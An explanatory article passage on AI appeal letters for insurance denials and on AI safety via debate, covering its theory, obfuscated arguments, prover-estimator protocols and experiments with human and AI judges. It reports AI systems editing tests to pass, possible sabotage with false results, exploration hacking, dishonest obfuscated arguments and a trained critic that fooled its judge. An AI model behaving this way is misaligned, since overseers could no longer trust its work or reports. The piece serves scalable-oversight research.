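Some of Claimable's success may have little to do with how well the AI writes. The company sometimes sends its letters to executives, politicians and journalists as well as to the appeals department. Scheetz and Bean report that in one case it contacted the patient's senator and governor, the insurer's chief executive and the billionaire Mark Cuban, an investor in Claimable. Cuban emailed the head of the patient's employer and posted about the case on LinkedIn. The insurer gave in within a day, but Cuban could not do this for everyone who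 gets a denial.

Success rates are also hard to measure. Counterforce's users send their own letters, so the organisation may learn the outcome only when somebody reports it, and people who win might be keener to do so. The makers publish figures without explaining how they count partial wins or patients who never reply. In the Commonwealth Fund (2026) survey, 30 percent of people who appealed a refusal before treatment got the recommended care and another 25 percent got an alternative, so the success rate is 30 or 55 percent, depending on whether an alternative counts as a win.

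None of this shows that the tools don't work. They could even help more patients while lowering the success rate per appeal, if they lead people to appeal more denials. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients appealed 11.5 of every 100 denials and won about 9. If AI led patients to appeal 20 of every 100, and the extra cases were weaker, so that the success rate fell to 60 percent, patients would win 12. The AI would look worse on the measure its makers advertise, even though patients would overturn three more of every 100 denials.

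The effect of AI is hard to find in overall trends such as New York's. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of denials there that outside reviewers overturned rose from 38 to 52.5 percent, while appeals grew from 4,128 to 9,805 a year, according to Clark (2026). Patients and doctors gained access to AI writing tools during those years, and better letters might explain some of the increase, but so might worse denials. Healthcare Dive lists human error, outdated clinical criteria and inappropriate behaviour by insurers among the possible reasons.

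### Trials of AI letters and of human lawyers

No published study of AI-written insurance appeals seems to have randomly assigned people to use AI, or even compared AI users with a matched group. A fair test would give the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of people with similar denials, then compare how many in each half got their care, counting everyone, including those who never sent a letter. Mello and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance "remains scarce", and insurers haven't published the data outsiders would need to find out.

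The closest research is about the quality of letters. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the same standard prompt for 29 scenarios in which kidney patients needed a drug that requires prior authorisation. They rated each letter for correctness and the strength of its clinical reasoning. The ratings are useful for finding mistakes, but the letters were first requests, not appeals, and the ratings don't show what an insurer would have decided.

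Researchers have tested help from human lawyers by lottery, with mixed results. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak worked with a Harvard student law clinic that represented people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The clinic offered its help at random to some of the 207 claimants in the study. Of those offered help, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The offer also delayed decisions by roughly two weeks.

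The clinic would have looked very effective if it had advertised only its 76 percent success rate. Claimable reports about the same rate, but we have no comparison figure for it like the clinic's 72 percent.

Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy then studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court, in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013). All 129 tenants got some help, such as instruction on how to fill in the court forms. A lottery decided which of them would also be offered a lawyer to handle the whole case. About two thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with a little over a third of the rest. But in a similar trial in a specialised housing court in the same state, the same researchers found no clear benefit from full representation over limited help.

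Several differences could explain these results. In the unemployment hearings, the official who decided the case also asked the questions, so a claimant could do well by turning up and answering honestly. Many of the people who contacted the clinic probably had good cases, and 72 percent won without the offer, which left little room for it to raise the win rate. The eviction cases were more adversarial. A tenant could lose a good defence by failing to raise it at the right time, and the lawyers screened for cases where they thought they could change the result. In both trials the comparison group could get some help elsewhere, so neither measured the effect of a lawyer against no help at all.

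An appeal to an insurer differs from both settings because it normally happens on paper and the first reviewer works for the insurer. Still, the trials suggest where an AI advocate is likely to make a difference. Marta's appeal needs one missing record, and a two-line letter might win it, so the AI would help her mostly by getting her to appeal at all. If a plan excludes a drug for a particular use, even an excellent letter is unlikely to get it covered. The AI should help most in cases between these two, where a patient has a right to the treatment but would have to know about an exception or a clinical study to prove it.

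## How could two arguing AIs help a judge who knows less than they do?

When an AI advocate argues against an institution's AI, the judge who decides between them may understand the case less well than either AI. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have worked on the similar problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Their proposal, called debate, is the main theoretical reason to expect that a contest between two AIs could lead a weaker judge to the truth. Even in theory, debate works only under certain conditions, which researchers took several years to identify.

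### Work that a supervisor cannot check

Developers often train an AI by asking people to rate its output and then adjusting it to earn better ratings. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares three kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They can't perform others but can still recognise success, as when a robot learns a backflip. In the hardest tasks they can't recognise success either, because a flaw is too subtle or the work too complicated.

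When judges can't spot the flaws in an AI's work, their ratings reward whatever looks right. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI doing social science research. It could calculate hundreds of statistics about different groups and write up only the most surprising one, and a reader of the finished paper might not notice. They also point out that when developers set up a programming exercise slightly wrong, AI systems often learn to edit the tests so that they pass.

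Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback on such work scalable oversight. Developers could train a second AI to point out flaws in the first one's answers, but people may be unable to judge whether the flaws are real, and adding a third AI to criticise the second raises the same problem. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AIs keep attacking each other's claims until they reach a disagreement small enough for a person to settle.

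### The debate game

The game has five steps:

1. Both AIs receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, which makes the game zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point. The debate follows one line of argument and ignores the rest, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. If the first AI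 switched to Hawaii, it would lose, because it would be admitting that it could not defend Alaska against Bali.

The zero-sum reward gives each AI a reason to expose the other's lies. If developers rewarded both AIs for appearing honest, the two could agree on a consistent lie. The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and an AI that trains on many debates should learn to answer honestly from the start. After training, it can answer the question without an opponent or a judge. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

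They find court cases a useful comparison, because experts there explain technical matters to judges and juries who lack their training. But a lawyer has to argue for the client, as an AI advocate would. In the 2018 game, each AI chooses its own position and may agree with the other, so neither AI has to defend a falsehood. An AI may also answer that the question is too hard, but it then has to defend that answer if its opponent disagrees.

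### A ledger with 1,024 entries

An arithmetic example shows why a short exchange can settle a large question. Suppose a company's ledger lists 1,024 payments. One AI, the defender, says they add up to £60,000, and the other, the challenger, says this is wrong. The true total is £59,900, but the judge has time to look up only one payment.

The defender must now give a total for each half of the ledger. It says £29,700 for the first 512 payments and £30,300 for the last 512. The judge checks that these add up to £60,000. If the full total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too. The challenger, which has added up the payments, picks the second half. The defender then splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way.

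| Halvings so far | Payments in dispute | Defender's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | £60,000 | £59,900 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | £30,300 | £30,200 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | £15,200 | £15,100 |
| 3 | 769 to 896 | £7,600 | £7,500 |
| 9 | 803 to 804 | £175 | £75 |
| 10 | 803 | £140 | £40 |

After ten halvings, only payment 803 is left. The judge looks it up, finds £40 and rules for the challenger. The judge has done ten additions and checked one entry. A ledger with a billion payments would need only 30 halvings.

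If the defender had spread the false £100 over several payments, the challenger would have had more false halves to choose from. If £60,000 had been correct, the defender could have given true totals throughout, and the challenger would have ended up disputing a true payment. The judge can therefore find out who was right about all 1,024 payments by checking one. But to expose a false total, the challenger must pick a false half every time, because after one mistake the defender can answer truthfully and win. The judge also needs to see the real payment. As Irving and colleagues put it, two AIs cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

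One example is counting the prime numbers below a very large number. The debaters repeatedly halve the range until one number remains, and the judge only has to add and check whether that number is prime.

### What the theory proves, and what it assumes

To find out how far this goes, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, *q*, which is a common definition of a practical program. By itself, *H* can answer only questions that it can solve within that time.

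With one AI to help, the judge *H* only has to check a solution *x* that the AI proposes, so *H* can handle puzzles like sudoku, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second AI attacks the solution, the question becomes whether some *x* survives every objection *y*, or ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀).

Computer scientists use the name PSPACE for the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Finding the best move in Go, with a limit on the length of the game, is one example. The theorem is that if the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play leads to the right answer.

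The theorem makes the strong assumption that the debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power. Training may not get close to perfect play. Irving and colleagues worry about cycles in which both AIs learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again.

The two AIs must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger one may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Developers can arrange this during training by having one model play both sides. Even equally strong debaters don't help if they are no better than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports gains only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

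Finally, unlike *H*, people make mistakes. They tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. They may also have to judge steps that contain unfamiliar words, or lose track of a debate that runs to a hundred statements. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or identifying and avoiding questions that people judge badly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate corrected some people's mistaken beliefs, but they also cite theoretical work in which a dishonest debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors.

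### Errors that nobody can find

The challenger in the ledger example could always find the false half by adding up the payments. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when the challenger can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and fixed several problems with the rules. But they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this. A long argument containing an error that neither the judge nor the opposing AI can find is called an obfuscated argument.

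*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. Both AIs can tell from a fast test that the number is not prime, but there is no publicly known fast way to find its factors. The defender still claims that it is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into, say, ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor.

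Exactly one of these ten assertions is false. The challenger knows this but can only guess which one, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing correctly. The defender then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and after three rounds the chance that the challenger has guessed correctly every time is 1 in 1,000.

The defender doesn't know where the error is either. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each AI see the other's internal workings, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. Here it would only confirm what the challenger already knows, that the defender is lying about the number. It wouldn't show the challenger which range to choose. The judge also can't reject every long argument that the challenger fails to refute, because honest ones would lose too.

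One solution is for the debaters to write out their whole argument, in steps that a person could check, instead of zooming in on parts of it. An AI programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates of this kind that an honest AI can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the full argument can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to zoom in, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

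### Asking for probabilities

In their prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer ask the opponent to find the error. One AI, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that "yes" is the right answer. The prover earns more the better the two agree.
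2. The prover breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
5. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns probabilities to these. If they imply a different figure for the subclaim from the one the estimator gave before, and the prover predicted the direction of the change, the prover earns points. If it predicted the wrong direction, it loses points.
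6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last small claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

In the prime number example, the estimator can be certain that one of the ten ranges contains a factor while giving each range only a 10 percent chance. The prover earns points only by showing that one of these figures is too high or too low. But it knows no more than the estimator about where the factor is, so on average it gains almost nothing. It also loses the reward in step 1, because the estimator said from the start that the number was not prime.

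The prover now has to find the opponent's error, and the estimator wins if neither AI can find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average with not much more computing power. The number of subclaims per round has to stay small, though, because their bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is that number. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

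They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if it knows the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ therefore means a more stable argument.

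For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. About 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most about 4 percent of the time, even if the errors tend to occur together. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single mistake overturns the result, so ρ is 50 and the same 1 percent chance of error could produce a wrong conclusion half the time. A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is fragile in the same way, with ρ equal to the number of steps.

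Without stability, a dishonest estimator could reach a badly wrong conclusion by getting each subclaim slightly wrong, and the prover would have no large error to point to. The protocol therefore rejects a claim when the prover has no stable argument for it, even if the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a true claim the safer mistake. They expect arguments to be stable where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument, and suggest computer-checked proofs for mathematics.

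An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition. The paper's guarantee still applies only on average over many questions. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on what the prover does, so developers would have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changes.

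Li and colleagues removed these last two limitations in October 2026 with a simpler game for the same kind of problem. The challenger can object that the defender's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if the objection is correct, the defender loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks one subclaim by a weighted lottery, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The challenger can work out the weights from the argument's structure without knowing which subclaims are true. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question.

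If two thirds of 99 studies supposedly support a false conclusion, the lottery has about a 1 in 4 chance of landing on a false subclaim. If the argument goes three levels deep, a single debate has about a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and about 300 repetitions would catch it more than 99 percent of the time. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³, or 970,299, items. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask people for their judgments.

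In the ledger example, a false total can depend on a single payment, so a lottery would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking payment 803, which is no better than checking payments at random. The original challenger needed only one attempt because it could add up the payments. A debate can be short if the challenger can find the error, or if the conclusion doesn't depend on any single step. When neither is true, current theory gives the judge no way to settle the question with a short debate.

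### How much the judge has to read

Human time is limited, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In their method, the defender writes down the result of every step in a long calculation, and the challenger points to one step as wrong. The judge reads which step the challenger chose and checks its two inputs and output. For a calculation with *s* steps, this takes at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

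If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least about log₂(*n*) bits, or 20 for a million-bit input. The method comes so close to this minimum that the judge's reading time need not limit debate.

But the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error in an obfuscated argument. It is also about bits, and a judge can check one step of a calculation much more easily than decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions that need human value judgments as open problems.

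### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a hypothetical AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the AI through debate and runs it in an isolated data centre, which it resets after each job. It would then have to defend four claims:

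1. Training has brought the AI close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because the company continues the debate training while the AI works.
4. In this setting, so few errors cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the AI deliberately avoids strategies that would earn it a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule it out.

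The second claim depends on a form of debate without obfuscated arguments, for which they rely on the prover-estimator version. It also depends on stability, for which they leave the evidence blank, and on judges who make no serious systematic errors. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but shared biases would not. A prover might also change a word's meaning between subclaims. The rules of prover-estimator debate do not prevent this, and the judge could miss the change because they see only the last small claim.

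The fourth claim limits the argument to settings where a few errors cannot do great harm. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous future systems will meet this condition.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* criticises AI safety cases more generally. Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers tend to use them to justify a finished system. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which relies mainly on how the company trains the AI and continues that training during use. The sketch's main weakness is missing evidence, and Buhl and colleagues themselves call the argument "not strong with current techniques".

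## What have experiments with AI debate found?

The theorems about debate assume near-perfect players, so they don't show how often a real person reaches the right answer after hearing two real AIs argue. Researchers measure this by giving judges questions whose answers the researchers already know and counting how often the judges pick the right one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most experiments the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

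People have usually judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Compared with no help, debate improved their accuracy most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges could not read. Debate has helped AI judges less reliably.

### Debates about a hidden text

The earliest experiments, in 2022, used short debates and failed to improve judges' accuracy, according to Carro and colleagues. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found a setting in which debate did improve accuracy. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, debated and judged questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

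Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies, in which a single consultant argues with no opponent. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 instead of 4. In a debate, each side can bring up whatever the other leaves out. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, a dishonest consultant never revealed the decisive evidence.

When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage: judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were wrong less often if it defended the wrong answer than if it defended the right one, so an opponent had few successful lies to expose.

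Khan, Hughes and colleagues used similar questions with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). For each argument, the software generated 16 drafts and kept the one that another AI rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debate, 78 percent after consultancy and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. For AI judges the figures were 76, 54 and 48 percent.

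Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In a debate, greater persuasiveness helped the side defending the right answer more, because that side had better passages to quote. In a consultancy, it mostly helped the adviser defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues expect this result to depend on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent its own version of the story, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell.

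Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues then tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Often the debaters had no secret document to quote and were only more capable than the judge. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank, according to Elasky and colleagues, and debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

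These results suggest that debate helped judges in the earlier studies in two ways. It helped them weigh arguments, and it showed them the relevant passages of a long story they had not read. Seeing those passages is valuable when a judge lacks the document, but that benefit is not evidence that a judge can follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

### People who start with a belief

Carro and colleagues studied people who often already had an opinion about the question, unlike judges of a story they have never read. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these never existed is likely to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

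The experiment involved 507 people in several groups, with roughly equal numbers of people who held true and false general beliefs. In the main debate group:

1. The judge picked the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argued for the two statements, in three turns each of at most 100 words.
3. The judge read the exchange, picked again and gave a new confidence rating.

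Each person judged only one debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group that dealt with a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The debate group's low starting figure makes its improvement look larger than it probably is. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would be right about half the time, but the group started below that. More than half of its 16-point gain only brought it up to 50 percent. Some of that could have happened without any learning, because people who guess wrong and then guess again will be right about half the time. The consultancy group started at 51 percent, so guessing again would not be expected to raise its score.

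The group was also smaller than the headline number. The percentages fit 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If 92 people guessed at random, 53 or more would be right about 9 percent of the time, so this group alone is weak evidence that debate helps people do better than guessing.

Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with others, and their accuracy started close to 50 percent. One group rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent and the other from 50.5 to 54.3 percent. The average across all three groups rose from about 48 to about 58 percent. A gain of around 10 points is therefore a better estimate than 16, and about four in ten judges still chose the false statement.

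Carro and colleagues found that judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate were 74 percent accurate, compared with 61 percent for all judges. But counting only these judges leaves out many others, and a dispute still has to be decided when the judge is unsure.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had stronger views. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. The judges assessed 121 claims, for example about how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, with access to relevant scientific sources. Judges could question them over three rounds.

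Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Both mainstream and sceptical judges gained about 7 points from debate, but consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by 5 points and lowered the mainstream judges' by 7.5. Accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy for mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher for sceptics. According to the paper's main text, the smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2), although a chart caption gives p < 0.01.

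Debate did better here in large part because judges were less likely to abandon correct answers. When a single consultant with sources to cite argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the true one, the judge kept the true answer only 49 percent of the time. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9 percent of all consultancies, compared with 8.6 percent of debates.

### AI judges

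Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Three other commercial models barely changed. Three small open models got worse, including Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

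The larger models probably started so high because their training data already contained the facts. Debate could add little, and a clever argument for the false statement could only mislead them. The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with such instructions was right 13 percent of the time before debates and 8 percent after. This is hard to interpret, because the researchers told the model both to keep the assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were good enough. Rahman and colleagues had a better result when they gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After debate, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the humans.

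In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues ran experiments to find out why some AI judges benefit from debate and others do not. One AI, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic decides whether to agree, and a weaker judge rules on whether the answer is correct. No information is hidden from the judge. The comparison with a single AI advising the judge is fairer than in most earlier work, because that AI defends its own answer rather than one it would reject.

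Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. They tried five pairings:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
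| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | None |

The range for the third pairing comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, consultancy worked better and debate's lead halved.

Even when the critic outperforms the judge, the judge must check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges who ruled correctly had worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairings, nearly all of them had. In the fourth, the judge had done so in 82 percent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but 31 percent after debate. Once a critic had spoken, this judge tended to summarise the disagreement and stop checking.

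Where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening message, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a minimum level of capability that the judge needs for debate to help. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the 2024 results for judges much weaker than the debaters fit this explanation.

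### Several judges instead of one

Courts often use more than one judge, and Carro and colleagues tested whether that helps. They recalculated the results from people's existing answers as if groups had voted. With a simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for humans in the study. Both figures started below 50 percent, so the same caution applies to these gains as before, but 65.3 percent is almost 8 points above what the main debate group achieved individually.

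Discussing the debate did not clearly make people more accurate. When groups of two to four people discussed it with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose by 3 points, which could be chance.

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, because these tend to cancel out, but copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes. No voting or discussion method significantly improved the accuracy of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, and seven judges did no better than three. In discussions among three copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18 percent of the time. Panels of seven that mixed models from different companies did better, with accuracy rising from 58.3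 to 64.3 percent during discussion. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, so either kind of variety could explain the gain.

### Training AIs to debate

In all of these experiments, the AIs had finished training before they debated, but the original proposal was to train them through debate. An early attempt to do this failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. The experiment again used questions about a text, and debaters had to argue for the side they were given.

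Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further in August 2026. Developers increasingly let one AI grade another's work during training. This invites reward hacking, in which the AI learns to earn high marks from a flawed grader without doing the task well. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems:

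1. The model, as solver, writes a solution.
2. The same model, as critic, argues that the solution is wrong, within a word limit.
3. A weaker model acts as judge and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. With six votes out of eight, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, while a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

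A gain of 2 points is modest. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell when a model has started to fool its grader, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic also tried to win by fooling the judge. In early runs, which had no word limit, it learned that the judge favoured longer criticism and soon won almost every exchange. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with these limits, the critic ignored instructions to be honest. In some versions its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to find fault anyway because it earned points only when the judge rejected the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict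 the players.

In a concurrent experiment, the solver's answers also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model had already nearly mastered its easier set of problems, so that team had to handicap the model's reasoning. The difference in difficulty might explain the different outcomes, but nobody has tested this directly.

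In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for persuading a weaker judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. The critic learned this only slowly, but the same model learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded just for that. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

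Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, but they saw no benefit with their normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add nothing, so an extra round may help only when the judge is struggling.

### When debate helped

The results for human judges are easier to compare side by side. The figures from Carro and colleagues are for the main debate group and the consultancy group.

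| Study | Debaters | Debaters' advantage | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | Had read the story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Had the story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 Turbo | Had the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Had scientific sources | 61 to 63% | 60% | 70% |
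| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Knew more | 41 to 51% | 49% | 58% |

People were 9 or 10 points more accurate after debate in every study except the 2023 one with GPT-4 debaters. Their final accuracy ranged from 58 to 88 percent. It was highest when the debaters could support their claims with quotations the judge knew were genuine, and lowest when the judge had to rely on the arguments alone. The most capable debaters, Claude Opus 4.5, produced the lowest accuracy, so better debaters did not make up for missing evidence. However, the studies also used different questions and judges, so evidence may not be the only reason accuracy varied.

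Debate's steady lead over consultancy is also partly due to the consultant having to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The COVID-19 study showed that such an adviser does real damage, and one free to say what it believes would mislead people less. Among the studies with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap and still found gains of 7 points or more from debate in three of five pairings.

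Debate helped AI judges that could check the arguments but didn't already know the answer. Judges that already knew the answer had little to gain and could be talked out of it, while judges too weak to check the arguments gained nothing or got worse. Debate helped human judges in a wider range of cases, including on topics where the debaters knew far more than the judges did, but none of the human studies tested long chains of reasoning.

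All these experiments used questions with a known right answer so that the researchers could score the judges. Kenton and colleagues expect that when a question has no known right answer, judges would find it substantially harder to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds plausible.

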